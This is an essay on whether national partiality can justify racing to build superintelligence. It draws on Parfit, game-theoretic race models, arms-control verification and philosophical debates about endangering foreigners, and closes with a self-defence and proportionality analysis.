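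| Maria helps Tom's child | Maria's child suffers both harms, Tom's suffers neither | Both children suffer the lesser harm |

Whatever Tom does, Maria's child will suffer less if she helps her own child. Tom is in the same position. But if each parent helps their own child, both children suffer the greater harm.

Parfit calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone successfully following it causes each person's own moral aims to be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. Maria succeeded at partiality, since she did the best she could for her child, but her child would have done better if both parents had ignored their special obligations. This complaint rests only on what happens to her own child, so it doesn't assume that she should care equally about Tom's.

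Two parents rarely face such a choice, but large groups often do. In another of Parfit's examples, poor fishermen are depleting their fish stocks. Each can feed his children slightly better by not limiting his catch, but if none limits his catch, all the children will be much worse fed. Parfit adds that if every government puts its own citizens first, the citizens of every country may do worse. A race to superintelligence could have that result.

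### Parfit's revision

Parfit would keep ordinary partiality except where it defeats itself. In those cases, he thinks everyone should ideally do what best achieves each person's partial aims, so Maria and Tom should help each other's children. When some people won't cooperate, each person should still do her part if she believes enough others will. "Enough" means that those who cooperate do better for their own children than if nobody had cooperated.

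In a hypothetical village, each parent who contributes takes ten units of benefit from her own child and gives every child one unit. If eight parents contribute, each of their children ends up two units worse off. If eleven contribute, each ends up one unit better off, and eleven is the smallest number for which this is true. But any one of the eleven could make her own child nine units better off by not contributing. Parents therefore need a moral rule, as well as love for their children, to keep contributing.

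With only two nations, both have to cooperate. Under Parfit's revision, a government should not race if it believes its rival won't either, even if racing alone would be better for its citizens.

Parfit allows for exceptions where love is involved. Suppose Maria and Tom each had four children in mortal danger, and each had to choose between saving one of their own and three of the other's. Two children would survive if both parents chose their own, and six if both chose the other's. Loving parents might be unable to let their own child die, and Parfit thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children in this way. But he thinks governments ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when doing so would be better for all their citizens. That seems right, because signing a treaty doesn't require a minister to love anyone less.

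Ordinary partiality may even require the treaty. If Maria and Tom could talk, each could do best for their own child by promising to help the other's child in return for the same promise. American and Chinese officials can talk, so loyalty to their compatriots gives them a reason to seek an agreement, though the same loyalty may also tempt them to break it in secret.

### Does partiality need to change?

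Self-interest can be self-defeating in the same way, but Parfit doesn't think this refutes it as a theory of what is rational for one person. He holds morality to a higher standard because, on most views, it tells people how they should all act. So a morality fails if everyone's moral aims become harder to achieve when everyone follows it.

Some defenders of partiality reply that Parfit has misdescribed it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, reports Arthur Kuflik's argument that common-sense morality already contains what Parfit wants to add. Under that morality, the fishermen should try to restrict their catches together, and it would be unfair for any of them to overfish while enough others hold back, because his children would benefit at the expense of the others' children. Parfit later granted this point. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective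 Self-Defeat*, lists four critics who think no revision is necessary. Hammerton also defends the revision against the charge that it merely patches the theory, since on Parfit's view it corrects a general mistake of ignoring the combined effects of people's acts.

Adams also thinks Parfit oversimplifies the aims of special obligations. A lawyer should advance her client's interests largely because she must keep faith with him, so a better outcome for him doesn't always mean she has done her duty better. Similarly, a government might owe its citizens honesty and a say in its AI policy as well as safety.

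For AI policy, it makes little difference whether Parfit or Kuflik is right. On either view, a government should join a fair pause if its rival will too. Neither view requires a government to pause alone, or a rich country to spend as much on foreigners' health as on its own citizens'. Parfit's argument applies only where everyone in a group would do better by cooperating, and he admits that the rich and powerful might lose from a rule of general impartiality.

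### Hostility, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between teams, which can be companies or countries. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

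The model represents hostility by a number *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

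*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Hostility and extra teams both reduce safety. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with *μ* = 1, so that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
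|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

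Partiality can raise *e*, but so can beliefs about how the winner would behave. An American official who cares only about Americans could still welcome a Chinese success if China would share its medical discoveries and leave Americans alone. Two impartial governments might be hostile if each thought the other would govern the world badly. Parfit's argument doesn't cover such a race, since neither government would be giving its own people priority.

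### An illustration with two nations

In an invented game, two equally capable nations each decide whether to race or pause. Pausing means taking enough time to make superintelligence safe, so one of them still builds it eventually. Each nation values winning safely at 1, a safe win by its rival at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If either races, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If nobody loses control, a nation that races alone wins 90% of the time, while nations that make the same choice each win half the time.

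Racing alone is therefore worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C*, which is 0.615 when *C* is 1. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| What happens | Value to the nation if *C* = 1 | Value if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both nations pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.615 | 0.015 |
| Both nations race | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| It pauses alone | −0.065 | −0.665 |

When *C* is 1, a safe win by the rival is half as bad as a catastrophe, compared with winning safely. Each nation does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 0.275 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the same structure as Maria and Tom's choice.

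When *C* is 5, the rival's safe win is only a sixth as bad as a catastrophe. Each nation would now rather pause if the other pauses. But if it expects the other to race, it races too, because the 15% risk exists whether or not it races, and pausing would only make defeat more likely. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when *C* reaches about 1.8.

Now suppose each nation values its rival's safe win as highly as its own, at 1. A mutual pause is then worth 1 to both, while racing alone is worth 0.7 when *C* is 1 and 0.1 when *C* is 5. Racing would add a risk of catastrophe for no gain, so the temptation to race disappears.

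A mutual pause can be stable even if each nation would still prefer to win. When *C* is 1, a nation has no reason to race against a rival that pauses if it values the rival's safe win at more than about 0.28. So if the likely winner could credibly promise to share the benefits and leave the loser alone, a mutual pause could become stable without either government caring more about foreigners.

The game also optimistically assumes that a mutual pause removes all risk. If the nations still faced a 5% risk after pausing, *C* would have to exceed 2.9, rather than 1.8, for neither to be tempted to break the pause.

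### When does a pause serve national self-interest?

In a May 2026 preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues analyse a more general game. Its main variables are how far the leader is ahead, the winner's advantage *W* (from 0 to 1), the cost *C* of losing control, and uncertainty *σ* about what it takes to build superintelligence. In this game, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. So a state has some reason to pause even against a racing rival, because it might still win and avoid the catastrophe, a possibility the invented game left out.

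If *P* is a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *B* is 0.15/*σ*, the state should pause in response to a rival's pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) − 1.

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the measure of hostility.) It should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

For equally capable states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

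| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pause if the rival pauses: *C* at least | Pause even if the rival races: *C* at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds". When the states are equal, *C* determines which of three worlds they are in. In Preemption, *C* is below the lower threshold and both states race. In Trust, *C* is between the thresholds and each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, *C* is above the higher threshold and both pause. The fourth world, Subversion, has a clear leader, which pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, this happens if the leader would win about 88% of equal contests and *C* is between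 about 1.4 and 3.6.

They present letting *C* exceed 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it is largely a change of scale, because hostility in the older model equals *W*/(1 + *C*). When *W* is 1, a *C* of 5 is the same as a hostility of one-sixth. A more important change is that states must either race or pause, which can make a mutual race and a mutual pause both stable.

Nobody has measured *C*, so each government will act on its own estimate. Roussel and colleagues argue in their preprint that governments increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence includes opinion polls from 2023, the creation of national AI safety institutes, and a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. This shows growing concern, but not whether leaders fear a catastrophe more than defeat. The researchers concede in *The Selfish Moratorium*,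 their summary for KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. Two of them also work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

The model is also much simpler than a real race. Two states choose once, at the same time, and agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries. They also note that leaders may put the next election ahead of their country's long-term interests, and that the loser of the race might still build its own superintelligence. In that case, a safe win by one country wouldn't end the danger. The 15% risk is a loose estimate from surveys about AI in general and doesn't measure how much danger racing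 adds.

### How much trust does a pause need?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and argue that this increases the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny at home.

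They illustrate this with an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

But the necessary confidence depends heavily on the payoffs. In the invented two-nation game, it varies with *C*:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | How likely the rival must be to pause |
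|---|---|
| 1 | Racing is better even if the rival is certain to pause |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 22% |

Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that a government which greatly fears losing control could accept imperfect evidence of its rival's restraint. But a government that fears losing control only slightly more than defeat would need to be almost certain that its rival was holding back.

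They also show how suspicion alone can start a race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will then build superintelligence itself, but it would hold back if it thought the chance of China doing so was below 10%.

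Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also try to show that racing need not be a prisoner's dilemma. On what they take to be the racers' view, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Because they doubt that a lead would be decisive and think racing is dangerous, they lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of both racing to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, a state gains nothing by holding back if its rival does too, and loses if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival's restraint would favour racing. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously. Their better argument is that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

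### Can rivals check that the other has paused?

Inspections could help even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented game with *C* at 1, keeping an agreement to pause is worth 0.5. Cheating is worth 0.615 if the rival doesn't notice, but only 0.275 if the rival notices early enough to race on equal terms. A 34% chance of detection that early is therefore enough to make cheating worse than keeping the agreement, but detection only a month before the cheating nation finishes wouldn't deter it.

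Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists cited by Katzke and Futerman, think arms control is rare because inspections have to show that a country is complying without exposing secrets that would help its rival attack. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests another reason to limit what inspectors report, since rivals may take more risks if they know each other's capabilities. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a country had paused without revealing how close it was to superintelligence.

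Arms control works best when military technology is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't part of everyday economic life. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project could meet both. It would probably need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect, and countries could keep these separate from the computers that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide further evidence.

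This is too optimistic about telling projects apart. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could find out more, but they might also see commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. The methods they describe would probably reveal a sudden national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but are less likely to reveal a company's gradual move from useful AI towards superintelligence.

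Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and the two governments announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. But talks provide no way to confirm that either country has stopped a project, and a government that meant to race could still take part in them.

They could still help if both governments already fear losing control more than they fear defeat. Each would then need evidence that the other feels the same way. A government that promptly reported a dangerous failure in its own AI, and said which projects it had halted as a result, would provide some of that evidence and put itself at a real disadvantage. It would provide more evidence if it let the other side check its claims.

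## May a nation put foreigners at risk to protect its own people?

Suppose a government has good evidence that its rival won't pause and that racing would make its own citizens safer. Racing would still increase the danger of people losing control of AI, and so put billions of foreigners at risk, most of them in countries that have no part in the contest. The government's duty to its citizens gives it a reason to race, but whether that reason is good enough depends on how much people may endanger outsiders to protect their own.

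### Helping and harming

Most people think partiality affects whom we should help much more than whom we may harm. A mother may feed her own child before she sends food to a hungry child elsewhere, but she may not steal another child's medicine, even if her own child needs it just as badly. Imposing a risk is harder to classify, because the risk may never harm anyone, and people put strangers in slight danger whenever they drive a sick child to hospital.

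In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan describes how the scope for partiality shrinks as we move from giving benefits to preventing harm to causing it. A parent may buy her child an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children. If she can't rescue everyone, she may save her own child instead of two strangers. But she may not kill an innocent child for his organs, even if that is the only way to save two of her own children. McMahan expects the limits on harming others to be stricter when the aim is to protect compatriots, because nationality is a weaker basis for partiality than family.

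McMahan doubts that shared values or a shared character can create duties between compatriots. Many members of a nation lack the supposed national character, and many foreigners have it. Feeling close to a group doesn't show that membership matters either. In one experiment, people who learned that they overestimated the number of dots on a screen began to favour others who did the same. McMahan instead bases duties to compatriots on fair play towards people who cooperate with us, and on gratitude to the nation for its language, culture and institutions.

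Gratitude gives an American official a reason to protect her country's institutions from a rival. It doesn't obviously permit her to endanger outsiders, since someone who owes his old teacher a great deal should repay her at his own expense. But racing to build superintelligence isn't as bad as killing a child for his organs, because the killer needs the child's body to carry out his plan, while a racing government would gladly get superintelligence without endangering anyone. McMahan's limits make racing hard to justify without clearly ruling it out.

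### Stricter duties to foreigners

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) argues that states sometimes have to treat foreigners better than their own citizens. He uses established law as a rough guide to morality. A state may conscript its citizens but not foreigners. It may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory, to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, but may not do the same to people across a border. It may allow factory fumes that harm its own citizens, but not fumes that do similar damage abroad.

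American law at the time limited a civilian nuclear reactor operator's liability to $560 million. Goodin says that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, this limit would not have reduced the damages owed to Canadians under international law.

Other duties favour citizens, such as the duty to protect them from attack when they are abroad. But the earlier examples are awkward for the view that citizenship simply strengthens the duties we owe everyone, which implies that poisoning a compatriot's air is worse than poisoning a foreigner's.

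One explanation is that a nation is a society for mutual benefit, whose members may impose burdens on one another because they share the rewards. Goodin rejects this because such a society would have to exclude people with severe disabilities who will never contribute more than they receive. It would also have to give full membership to guest workers who contribute a lot, which many countries refuse to do.

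Goodin argues that special duties are general duties that have been assigned to particular people. If a hundred people on a beach all swim out to a drowning man, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, governments look after their own citizens because this is an effective way to protect everyone. Since the assignment gets all its force from the general duty, the general duty can override it. Goodin adds that if someone's state can't or won't protect him, as with refugees, all states are jointly responsible for him.

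Goodin's account weighs heavily against racing to build superintelligence. A lifeguard who saved the swimmers in her section by pushing others under would have misunderstood her job. Uncontrolled AI is also much like fumes drifting across a border. Americans might accept some danger from AI because they expect to share the benefits and can vote out a reckless government, but Ghanaians can't vote in American elections. Ghana's government also can't stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from building superintelligence, so on his view the United States and China can't dismiss the safety of Ghanaians as Ghana's responsibility.

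Lawyers may have written these rules to prevent quarrels between states, which would make them weaker evidence about what people owe foreigners. McMahan also objects that no parent could believe her duties to her child are a matter of administrative efficiency. That is a good objection to Goodin's general theory, but it is weaker for officials, who did receive their duties by appointment.

### When does nationality matter?

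A defender of national partiality could reply that nationality matters in some situations and not in others. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* develops this idea, starting with smaller groups. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Stroud, a musician may be permitted to buy a new bow for the poor cellist in her quintet instead of giving the money to famine relief. The musician has no such permission if the cellist needs money for something unrelated to the quintet, but parents have special reason to care about almost everything in their children's lives.

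Compatriots fall in between. They have special reason to care about one another's health, safety and education, but only in settings connected with their shared national life. Suppose two compatriots on separate holidays survive a plane crash on a remote island, along with people of many other nationalities. Neither should give the other extra supplies because of their shared nationality. But if a ship from their country's navy arrives with limited room, its crew may take their compatriots first. The crew of a passing fishing boat from the same country should ignore nationality.

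The essay uses these cases to defend partiality in war. Several philosophers have argued that if people may not kill a foreign bystander to save a compatriot in ordinary life, a state may not give its own people extra weight in war. Even David Miller, a leading defender of national loyalty, thinks it would be wrong to divert a runaway trolley from a compatriot towards a foreigner. The essay responds that the trolley case resembles the island, while war resembles the naval rescue, because war threatens the institutions that compatriots share and the enemy often attacks people for their nationality.

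Racing has features of both. A rival that wanted to dominate the United States would threaten Americans as Americans, and their government would respond through institutions they share. But an AI system that escaped human control would endanger people whatever their nationality, like the plane crash. So a government may have special reason to protect its citizens from domination, but no special reason to put their survival first when it decides how much risk of extinction everyone should bear. A private AI company that claims to be racing for its country is in an even weaker position, because unless it is acting for the state, it is more like the fishing boat than the navy.

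The essay also discusses a strange consequence of the argument. Suppose an attacker is about to remove a man's life-saving medical device, and his compatriot can stop the attacker only with a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. On this argument, throwing the grenade is wrong if the man owns the device, but might be permissible if the national health service supplied it. Who owns the device seems a flimsy reason to kill two people. The essay replies that war differs from peace in much deeper ways, but it leaves open whether national partiality is ever strong enough to justify seriously harming outsiders.

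### Lazar on killing for loved ones

Lazar's *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* gives partiality more weight. (Associative duties are special obligations that arise from relationships.) He begins with a problem for anyone who thinks some wars are justified. Many philosophers say that killing in a just war violates no rights, because the people soldiers deliberately kill have lost their right to life by contributing to an unjust threat, which makes them liable to be killed. But if a small contribution is enough, almost every adult in a modern state is liable, since adults vote and pay taxes. If liability requires a large contribution, many ordinary soldiers aren't liable.

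Lazar concludes that every likely war violates rights, so if war is ever justified, something must outweigh those rights. He thinks duties to family, friends and comrades can sometimes do so. In a 1944 survey, American infantrymen named loyalty to their group and thoughts of home among their main reasons for continuing to fight. Lazar argues that armies can act on behalf of a whole community, carrying out its members' duties to protect their loved ones.

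On this view, a government might race on behalf of millions of parents. This argument is stronger than the appeal to nationality, because few people doubt that parents owe their children protection. Lazar sets aside whether people have such duties to compatriots simply because they are compatriots. He also denies that his argument permits soldiers to kill noncombatants intentionally.

In *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, McMahan praises Lazar's paper and agrees that war inevitably kills people who aren't liable to be killed. According to Lazar's *A Reply to McMahan*, McMahan's central objection is that Lazar doesn't explain how duties to loved ones can override the duty not to kill such people intentionally. This objection is less damaging to the case for racing, which wouldn't kill anyone intentionally.

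The number and position of the bystanders are a bigger problem for applying Lazar's argument to AI. More than six billion people live outside both China and the United States, and they too have children to protect. A parent in Lagos could ask her government to resist America's AI race for the same reason an American parent might support it. The duties Lazar describes would then justify opposite policies in different countries, and the American parent would have no reason to expect anyone in Lagos to accept the danger.

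### Does partiality favour people who are already safe?

Scheffler's distributive objection is that special obligations favour insiders over needier outsiders. It is strongest when the insiders already have rich relatives and a powerful government. His lecture *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994) connects this kind of moral disagreement with the political forces that bring nations together and those that drive them apart.

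The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply based on the work of W. D. Ross. When someone makes a friend, she owes the friend more without owing strangers less. Members of a group also have to help one another, so their extra benefits come with extra burdens. As long as outsiders receive everything they are owed, only a very strict egalitarian would object that insiders receive more. According to *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism*, Scheffler's later book *Boundaries and Allegiances* argues for a middle way between two extremes, one of which gives priority to general duties of equality.

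Ross's reply works fairly well for public spending. If the United States spends a billion dollars on its own hospitals and still meets its duties to poor countries, nobody abroad is worse off than they should be. The reply works badly for racing, because people have a duty not to endanger strangers' lives without a very good reason. A Bangladeshi farmer would bear the same extra risk of extinction as an American, and might get few of the benefits if America won. The winner should promise to share them, but that promise would not help the farmer if the race killed him.

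### Vance and Pope Francis on the order of love

Vice President Vance and Pope Francis had a similar public disagreement in early 2025. Vance, a Catholic convert, told Fox News that Christians should love their family first, then their neighbours, their community, their fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. He defended this online by citing *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love". In a letter to the American bishops that February, Francis denied that Christian love spreads outwards from one circle of people to the next. He said the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger from a hostile group, shows the true order of love.

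Vance and Francis were arguing about immigration and deportation, not AI. Vance's list would matter for AI if it gave Americans' safety priority over everyone else's, but it ranks only whom to love first and doesn't cover what people may do to those further down. Someone could accept all of it and still think it wrong to endanger a foreigner's child for the sake of an American one. Francis's parable doesn't settle the question either, because it is about making a sacrifice to help a stranger, and a government that races to build AI might say it is protecting its people from an attack.

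### Could racing be self-defence?

Self-defence is the best justification for racing. If a rival is already risking American lives, Americans can claim a right to defend themselves, even at some risk to bystanders. People who reject national partiality could accept this argument, because everyone has that right.

Partiality may still affect how much danger bystanders must bear. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* reports a case from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. An attacker is about to kill someone, and a third person can save the victim only with a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks an unrelated person may not throw it, but the victim's father may, even if it kills more than one bystander. He thinks a nation at war may likewise give some preference to its own civilians over enemy civilians it kills as a side effect.

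Unlike the grenade, racing might not stop the threat. Suppose two families live above a village and dig for gold with explosives. If one family's blasting might bring the hillside down, the other can't protect its children by blasting too, unless finding the gold first would make its rival stop.

The justification for racing therefore depends largely on how racing changes the total risk. Suppose the rival's project alone has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If a more careful country could cut that chance to 8% by winning, foreigners would be safer too, and the country could defend racing without appealing to partiality. If the chance stayed at 10%, foreigners would have little reason to complain about the risk. But if racing raised it to 13%, the government would be protecting its citizens from domination by putting other people's lives at risk. It would need partiality to justify this,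 and self-defence is also hardest to establish in this case.

The government would first have to show that racing was necessary, meaning that no less dangerous policy would protect its citizens about as well. It would have to explain why it couldn't rely on a verified pause, better security against theft, or the threat of sabotage. It would also need good evidence that the rival was racing, which is doubtful in China's case. A rival that might race one day isn't yet attacking anyone, and a country that provoked its rival into racing has a much weaker claim to be defending itself. Otherwise, each country could justify racing by citing the other's race.

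Self-defence must also be proportionate, so even when necessary it is wrong if it does too much harm compared with the harm it prevents. The rival's officials may have lost some of their protection against harm by threatening others, but Lazar's argument about liability suggests that ordinary Chinese taxpayers haven't, and people in neutral countries certainly haven't.

Take the invented example in which racing cuts each American's risk of domination from 20% to 10% but raises everyone's risk of death from 5% to 8%. In expectation, it spares 34 million Americans from domination, at the price of about 10 million more American deaths and 230 million more deaths abroad. If foreigners gain nothing from an American victory, racing is proportionate only if each American counts for much more than a foreigner:

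| How bad domination is | Foreigners each American must outweigh |
|---|---|
| As bad as death | 10 |
| Three-quarters as bad | 15 |
| Half as bad | 34 |
| Three-tenths as bad or less | No number is enough |

These are expected deaths, and the extra risk would most likely kill nobody. But the protection from domination is also only a chance, so it would be unfair to discount the deaths for being uncertain and not the protection.

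A defender of racing could fairly object that a rival with superintelligence might dominate the whole world, in which case Europeans and Brazilians would also benefit from an American victory. That would make racing easier to justify, but only by counting foreigners' interests. Some foreigners might also fear American domination as much as the rival's.

Smaller risks are easier to defend. If one American counts as much as two foreigners and domination is as bad as death, racing is proportionate as long as it adds no more than about 0.8 percentage points to everyone's risk of death. If domination is half as bad, the limit is 0.4 points. Nobody has measured how much risk racing would add, so a government that claimed self-defence would be risking foreigners' lives based on its own estimate.
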